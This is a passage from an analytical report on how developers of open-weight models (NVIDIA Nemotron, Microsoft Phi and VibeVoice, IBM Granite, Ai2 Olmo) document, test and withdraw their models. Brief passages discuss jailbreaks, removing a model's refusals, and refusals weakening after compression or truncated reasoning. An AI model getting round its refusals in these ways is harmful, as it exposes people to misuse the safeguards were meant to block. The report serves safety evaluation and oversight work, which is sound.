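Ultra's model card has the most serious gap, given how capable the model is. NVIDIA promised to keep risk-evaluation data in its model cards, but none of the 35 rows of benchmark results in Ultra's card covers refusals, jailbreaks, weapons or offensive hacking. The closest is a test of whether the model avoids making up facts. Ultra scored 78.7 on it, ahead of all six rivals, three of which scored below 8. That score is useful to someone who wants reliable answers, but it doesn't measure the risk of misuse.

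A similar gap affects Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has only 3 billion active parameters. In the model's card, NVIDIA (2026) reports 76.9 on GPQA's science questions and 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Both scores exceed the limits in the example screen based on gpt-oss-120b, so Lightning would need expert tests under that screen. The card has no safety scores, and its ethics section refers readers to a separate safety tab.

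For the newest Phi, the evaluator should also compare the tests with the uses Microsoft recommends. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks* describes the model as available "for experimental purposes" but also calls it a compelling base for agents that find and operate buttons, menus and text fields. The experimental label doesn't prevent people from building such agents. The published defect rates cover answers to text and image prompts, so they don't show whether an agent built on the model would carry out a harmful task.

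### A close reading of Nemotron 3 Nano's safety subcard

NVIDIA's subcards might fill the gaps in its main cards. *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes the safety subcard for the smallest general model in the company's current family. The subcard is a form with fixed fields, and the last field states that NVIDIA developed the model under its policies for responsible data handling and risk mitigation. NVIDIA answers "True" and then names two datasets it used "for content safety evaluation to ensure the safety of this model".

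The subcard doesn't give a score for either dataset, the number of prompts, the grading method, a pass mark or the result for any other model. Readers can tell that NVIDIA ran some kind of evaluation, but not whether Nano complied with, say, 1% of the harmful prompts or 40%.

One of the two datasets, Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, is public. NVIDIA also used it to train a guard model, built on Google's Gemma 3 4B, that filtered Nano's training data. If the dataset leaves out a kind of harm, the filter may let it into the training data and the evaluation may then miss it. The subcard doesn't report how much material the filter removed.

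There may be a more direct overlap. In its cards for Super and Lightning, NVIDIA lists this dataset among the sources for their synthetic safety training. If NVIDIA also used it for Nano, it may have tested the model on prompts similar to those it had trained on. A separate set of test prompts would solve this, but NVIDIA doesn't mention one in the subcard.

NVIDIA describes the other dataset as an internal one "specialized for minority sexuality". The phrase may refer to sexual content involving minors, since the same field mentions scanning for child sexual abuse material. It could also refer to content about sexual minorities, in which case the test might look for insults or for unnecessary refusals. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check the prompts to see which meaning is right.

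Another field covers the model's "life critical impact", which NVIDIA marks "Not Applicable". That is reasonable for the uses NVIDIA lists, such as chat, programming and customer service. But anyone can download Nano and ask it about drug doses, and the answer doesn't account for the harm a mistake there could cause.

NVIDIA could make the subcard much more useful with a few more lines. For each dataset, it could give:

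- the exact model file and whether reasoning was on or off
- the number of harmful and harmless prompts, and whether any came from the training data
- the share of each that the model refused
- the grader, and how often a person checked its decisions
- the refusal rate NVIDIA required before release

NVIDIA presumably has most of this information if it ran the evaluation. It could publish the rates for the private dataset without publishing the prompts.

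### Compressed and base versions

Developers often publish several versions of a model under nearly the same name, and some of these are compressed. Compression, also called quantisation, rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. The common BF16 format uses 16 bits per weight, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses about four. Converting a model with 30 billion parameters from BF16 to NVFP4 shrinks its weights from about 60 gigabytes to a little over 15. The rounding changes the model's calculations slightly, which can turn a borderline refusal into an answer.

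The Lightning card is for the BF16 version, but NVIDIA recommends that version mainly for further training and research, and directs anyone who wants to run the model in a product to the NVFP4 version. The card also has instructions for making another four-bit version that runs on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The benchmark results on this card therefore don't describe the behaviour of the versions many people will use.

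An evaluator should also confirm which weights are in the download. NVIDIA's catalogue gives a compressed download size of 20.1 gigabytes for the BF16 version, about a third of what its weights should need, though the catalogue may be wrong or may count the files differently. In the instructions for the home version, NVIDIA also left a note to replace what appears to be an internal web address "before publish". These problems suggest that nobody checked the page line by line, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on it for the details of a version, but neither problem shows that the model is unsafe.

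Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks, as Help Net Security reports. Good capability scores for a compressed model therefore don't show that it still refuses harmful requests. Yet NVIDIA recommends Lightning for post-training and for producing compressed versions, and Microsoft encourages developers to fine-tune Phi for their own use, though it also recommends adding safeguards.

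To find out whether compression has weakened a model, a tester can give the original and the compressed version the same harmful prompts. Let b be the number of prompts that only the original refused, and c the number that only the compressed version refused. The tester then calculates:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance, by the usual 5% standard. Suppose the original refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts and the compressed version refuses 880. If b is 30 and c is 10, the result is 10, which is good evidence that compression weakened the refusals. If b is 65 and c is 45, the result is only 3.6, although the totals are the same. In either case, the tester should read the answers to the b prompts, since one detailed answer about a weapon matters more than several mild insults.

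How much to test again depends on what changed:

| Version | What differs from the tested assistant | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Rounded weights | Refusals, over-refusals and jailbreaks, on the same prompts |
| Other reasoning setting | Less written reasoning, or none, before the answer | The same tests in each setting |
| Fine-tuned or merged | New training or another model's weights | All safety tests, plus the new use |
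| Base | No post-training | What it could help someone do, including after further training |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook because changing it doesn't change the weights. Ultra's users can turn reasoning off, choose a medium setting or limit the reasoning's length. If the reasoning exceeds the limit, the software can cut it off, perhaps before it leads to a refusal. A card should therefore state which setting the developer used for its safety tests.

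OpenAI handled the derived gpt-oss-safeguard models well. It published separate results for them, including an initial test in several languages, instead of relying on the scores of the original gpt-oss models.

### Licences as safeguards

A licence can't prevent the harmful uses it forbids. To enforce a condition, the developer has to discover that someone broke it, identify them and take legal action. All three are hard when the person runs the model at home.

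| Licence | Releases | What it means for someone who removes the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License | Nemotron 3 Nano | The 2025 version ended the user's rights unless they added a similar guardrail |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | Nemotron 3 Super | The card advises against it; any binding condition would be in the licence |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Permissive licence; the cards advise against it |
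| Apache 2.0 | Granite, Olmo | Permitted |
| MIT | Phi-3.5-mini, Aion Instruct | Permitted |

NVIDIA's older clause applied to anyone who disabled a guardrail without a "substantially similar" replacement suited to their use. The same words now appear as advice in the model cards for Super, Ultra and Lightning. NVIDIA licenses Ultra and Lightning under OpenMDW, an open licence written for AI models. Advice in a model card isn't a licence condition, so ignoring it doesn't by itself end someone's right to use the model.

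The older clause gave a company's lawyers a reason to insist on a filter, and it gave NVIDIA grounds to act against a business that openly sold an unrestricted Nemotron. But it would hardly have deterred criminals, and it could have discouraged legitimate testers, because a researcher who removed a model's refusals for a worst-case test risked losing the right to use the model. A permissive licence makes such tests easier, so the change isn't simply a loss for safety.

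The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't limit what people may use a model for, although ordinary laws against fraud or hacking still apply. In the Phi-3.5-mini card, Microsoft lists uses that need extra care but adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence. An evaluator should read such lists as a guide to what Microsoft didn't test.

The evaluator should also keep a copy of the licence that came with the weights. A copy of the Ultra card hosted by Dell lists the NVIDIA Open Model License in the heading but OpenMDW 1.1 in the text below. Under the older NVIDIA terms, a company that retrained Ultra and weakened its refusals might have lost its licence, so its lawyers would need to know which document applies.

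### Transparency scores

IBM reportedly scored 95 out of 100 for Granite 3.3 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates how much AI companies disclose. The index covers topics such as training data, computing power and company policies, as well as risks. The score means that IBM publicly answered most of the index's questions.

A company can be transparent about its safety testing without its model being safe. Suppose company A publishes every prompt and answer from a test in which its model complied with 60% of harmful requests. Company B's model complied with 2%, but B publishes nothing. A would deserve the better transparency score even though B's model did better on the test. Disclosure is still valuable because outsiders could only confirm A's figure. It lets people find errors and decide for themselves whether a result is good enough.

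Transparency scores also go out of date. IBM has released Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 since the version in the index, and the Granite 4.2 card has no safety benchmark. A buyer who relied on the score of 95 would expect more information about the current model than its card provides.

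## What happened when problems surfaced after release

Microsoft has withdrawn two open models made by its own researchers, neither of them part of the Phi family. In April 2024 it deleted WizardLM-2, a family of language models, because the researchers had skipped a required safety test. In September 2025 it took down the code for VibeVoice, a speech model, because people were misusing it.

### WizardLM-2 and the skipped test

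A team at Microsoft Research Asia built WizardLM-2 and called it competitive with GPT-4, as *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* recounts. The 8x22B version of WizardLM-2 was a retrained copy of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

Microsoft removed the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours of their release. On 16 April the team apologised on X, in a post that Android Authority reproduces. The team said it hadn't published a model for months, didn't know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks for abusive, violent or otherwise offensive text. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

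Microsoft had a rule that should have prevented this. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. According to an employee, the board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. But the team could upload the weights without the board's approval, so the rule depended on researchers remembering it. A developer can fix this with little effort by having someone outside the team do the final upload, and only after seeing the approval.

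The model remained available after Microsoft deleted the files. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet. One copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, posted by a user named alpindale, was still online in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

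Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the toxicity results or released the model again. The team has since moved to the Chinese company Tencent. The WizardLM account on Hugging Face has no public models, although a release could have appeared under another name.

Outsiders did test the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports the results of 9,900 prompts that the testing company Vijil ran on WizardLM-2 and two Mixtral models. OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 online before the test and was selling access to it, so it had a reason to hope for a good result. The table gives pass rates as percentages, and its last row is the average, recalculated from OctoAI's nine categories.

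| Test | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mixtral-8x22B base model | WizardLM-2 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks (50 prompts) | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Insults (1,000 prompts) | 95.4 | 75.6 | 96.5 |
| Severe toxicity (1,000 prompts) | 96.8 | 79.8 | 97.4 |
| Overall score, as published | 92.93 | 89.46 | 98.33 |
| Average of the nine categories | 98.49 | 89.46 | 98.33 |

Mixtral 8x7B Instruct averages 98.49 across the nine categories, slightly above WizardLM-2. The published overall scores put WizardLM-2 more than five points ahead because Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's score, unlike those of the other two models, isn't a plain average of the categories. By OctoAI's figures, then, WizardLM-2 was about as polite as an ordinary assistant of the time, and its large lead over the base model is unsurprising.

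WizardLM-2 failed two of the 50 adversarial prompts, while the other models failed none. With so few prompts, WizardLM-2's true failure rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. None of the prompt categories covers weapons, fraud or hacking.

The model might well have passed the test that the team skipped, but the team published the weights without knowing whether it would. The team would have made the same mistake with a more dangerous model.

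### VibeVoice and the misuse that followed

According to the log on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft released the text-to-speech model on 25 August 2025. It could turn a written script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code.

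In an earlier version of this announcement, preserved in someone else's copy of the page, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The current log omits that condition, which Microsoft could hardly have met once the weights were public. Microsoft refers to "instances" of misuse in the log, but the installation section of *VibeVoice TTS*, a mirror of the project's documentation, reads "Disabled due to widespread misuse". Microsoft doesn't describe the misuse in either place.

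The removal was also incomplete:

| Part of VibeVoice | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Text-to-speech code | Microsoft removed it from GitHub, and volunteers kept copies |
| Larger model (VibeVoice-Large, or 7B) | Microsoft reportedly removed it from Hugging Face, and others reposted it |
| Smaller model (VibeVoice-1.5B) | Still on Microsoft's own account in August 2026 |
| Realtime model (0.5B) | Microsoft released it in December 2025 with more safeguards |

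The account of the larger model's removal comes from a third party's archive, *vibevoice-models*, which gives the same date of 5 September. *VibeVoice Models*, from a community account named vibevoice, lists copies of both August models. Its copy of the larger one showed about 21,700 downloads by December 2025. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still offers the smaller model's weight files from the launch, so removing the code made that model less convenient to run but didn't withdraw it.

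Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* lists the safeguards in the December model. The most important is that Microsoft left out the acoustic tokenizer, the component that converts a recording into the data the model needs to imitate a voice, so users have to choose from preset voices. This is a stronger measure than a separate filter because users can't switch on a component that the download doesn't contain.

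The other two safeguards are a spoken notice that AI generated the audio and an inaudible watermark. The card for the larger August model already mentioned a spoken notice, which evidently didn't prevent the misuse. Anyone with an audio editor can cut the notice out. The watermark could help an investigator confirm where a recording came from, but it won't help someone who hears a fake voice on the phone.

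Microsoft weakened the new protection by leaving its two August releases available. Its card for the realtime model refers users who want several speakers to the "other VibeVoice models", with links to both, and someone who wants to imitate a particular person can follow the same links. The card also says Microsoft hasn't licensed the model for impersonation, but the page lists the licence as MIT, which has no such restriction.

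Microsoft anticipated this kind of harm, warning in its risk notes for VibeVoice that people could use convincing speech for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. A toxicity test wouldn't have measured that risk, because a sentence like "please transfer the money today" is harmless as text. The relevant test would have the model imitate a consenting tester and count how many colleagues believe the recording is real. Microsoft hasn't published such a test for the August release, and it's unclear whether it ran one.

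### Withdrawals at the other developers

The two withdrawals became public because the files disappeared and Microsoft or its researchers gave a reason. A developer that quietly replaces a faulty file, or never looks for misuse, may leave no public record, so the withdrawals don't show that Microsoft's checks were worse than those of NVIDIA, IBM or Ai2.

A missing model isn't proof of a safety problem either. A website post called *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* claims that Microsoft has also taken down a family of image models, but gives no reason. Microsoft may have removed them for legal or technical reasons. An evaluator comparing the four developers should therefore ask each one which versions it has withdrawn, when and why.

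### What independent tests found

Independent tests can also reveal problems a developer missed. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark mentioned earlier, grades ordinary safety too, with a benchmark named AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Developers can practise on 12,000, and MLCommons keeps another 12,000 private for the official test.

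The private half reduces the risk of overlap between training and test prompts, a weakness in the Olmo and Nemotron 3 Nano results. A developer could still improve its grade by training on the practice prompts, if the private prompts are similar enough.

A group of evaluator models flags answers that break the benchmark's rules. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the share of flagged answers determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. The grades are mostly relative to the safety of two small open-weight models, so "Good" roughly means that a model did no worse than those two, not that it met a fixed safety standard.

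| Model | Language | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-3.5-MoE | English | Very Good |
| Microsoft Phi-3.5-mini | French | Good |
| Ai2 OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct | English | Last in a list that runs from the best grade down |
| NVIDIA Llama 3.3 49B Nemotron Super | French | No grade, because NVIDIA opted out |

Phi-3.5-MoE received the same MLCommons grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one grade higher than GPT-4o, which is impressive for a model anyone can download. The grade supports Microsoft's finding that the model usually refused direct requests. But MLCommons doesn't test sustained conversations, so the grade doesn't reflect the weakness to longer role-play that Microsoft reported.

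MLCommons also ran Phi-3.5-MoE through a hosted service. Before applying its grade to the downloaded weights, an evaluator should confirm that the service didn't filter the prompts or answers. The French result for Phi-3.5-mini is easier to apply because MLCommons lists that model among those with no outside filter.

Sampling error is small with 12,000 prompts, but MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty, partly because the evaluator models make mistakes and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The prompts imitate users with little or moderate knowledge, so a good grade doesn't predict how a model would respond to an expert.

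Ai2's openness in 2024 did not come with a strong safety score for OLMo. That result has little bearing on Olmo 3, because Ai2 has since changed its safety training and released two more generations.

NVIDIA either prohibited MLCommons from benchmarking Nemotron Super or asked it to leave out the result. MLCommons doesn't record which, and NVIDIA could have had an ordinary reason, such as a disagreement about the settings. The opt-out matters less than it would for a closed model because anyone with the weights can run the 12,000 practice prompts. But a private run wouldn't produce an official grade that buyers could compare with other models' grades.

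Some of the most useful outside results for more recent Granite and Nemotron models come from a competitor, Ai2, which ran its safety suite on Granite 3.3 8B and Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to compare them with Olmo 3. IBM later ran the same suite on Granite 4.1 8B and got an average close to Ai2's for Granite 3.3 8B. The models differ, so this isn't a direct check, but it suggests that IBM didn't run the suite much more leniently than Ai2 did.

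Neither Ai2's comparison nor these AILuminate grades cover Nemotron 3 Ultra, Granite 4.2 or Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Testers could start with the newest Phi model's weakness on images, since MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark already combined text with images.

### What a developer can still do

Correcting the model card takes minutes, but it reaches only people who return to the page. A useful correction lists the affected files, describes the fault, gives the date and links to a safer version. It should also cover compressed copies, since many users never download the original. Microsoft dated its VibeVoice notice but didn't say what people had done with the model, so a company already using it couldn't tell whether its customers were at risk. Evaluators should save a dated copy of any notice they rely on, because the developer can rewrite it.

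Publishing a better version may get ordinary users to switch if the replacement is more useful. In Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, the realtime model, which has preset voices, showed 649,000 downloads in July 2026, and the older 1.5-billion-parameter model showed 35,100. The two do different jobs, so safety probably had little to do with why most downloads from Microsoft's account were of the realtime model. People who wanted to copy someone's voice had good reason to stay with the older model.

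Developers can also use what outsiders learned about one version when making the next, as IBM intends to do with the jailbreaks from its bug bounty. They should test the new model for the old failures and publish the results for both versions, because otherwise there may be no evidence of a fix beyond a higher version number.

A developer can ask websites to remove copies, but copyright law gives it little help if it released the model under a permissive licence. The person who posted *VibeVoice 7B*, a copy of the larger speech model, notes that the MIT licence permits redistribution and invites anyone who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. The same problem would arise with Phi, Granite or Olmo, whose licences also let people share copies. The developer would have to persuade the website that the model breaks the site's own rules or the law.

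Removing a model from a large website still makes it harder for casual users to find and warns companies that something may be wrong. But the copy of VibeVoice 7B came from ModelScope, a different model website, so a developer would need to contact several hosts and keep looking for new uploads.

A developer can contact companies that run the model for others. A hosting company can switch off a model for all its customers at once, but it may not want to. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, OctoAI kept it online as an "experimental" model and published an article promoting the service.

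These measures all work better if, before publication, the developer lists the known hosts and gives someone the authority to contact them. For a model with an obvious route to misuse, the developer could also offer a hosted version for a few weeks before releasing the weights. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within 11 days. During a hosted trial, it could have turned the service off or removed the acoustic tokenizer before anyone had a copy. People planning serious crimes might wait for the weights, so a trial without misuse wouldn't prove that the model was safe to publish.

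### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Requests to remove a model from Hugging Face may soon go to a company that NVIDIA owns. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy the website for $12.93 billion. He said it has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users.

NVIDIA hasn't completed its purchase of Hugging Face, but expects to in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* notes that regulators must approve the deal. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether it would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing.

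Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's CEO in November 2026, and Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-source AI whoever led NVIDIA, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026).

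Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to "every model builder" and that developers won't need NVIDIA's chips to use it. He also expects NVIDIA to help improve the site's safety and its evaluation of models. The announcement doesn't mention how Hugging Face would handle a request to remove a dangerous model, or who would decide.

That decision would involve a conflict of interest. NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, and competitors including Microsoft and IBM publish there too. If testers found a serious fault in a Nemotron model, NVIDIA would be both its developer and the owner of the main website distributing it. It could act faster than an outside host because it would know the model well, but it would also have a commercial reason to delay. If the fault were in a rival's model, NVIDIA would have a commercial reason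 to act quickly.

Hugging Face could reduce the conflict by publishing its removal rules before the sale closes, along with a log of the date and reason for each removal. An outside panel could hear appeals about NVIDIA's own models. Even then, the rules would cover only files on Hugging Face.
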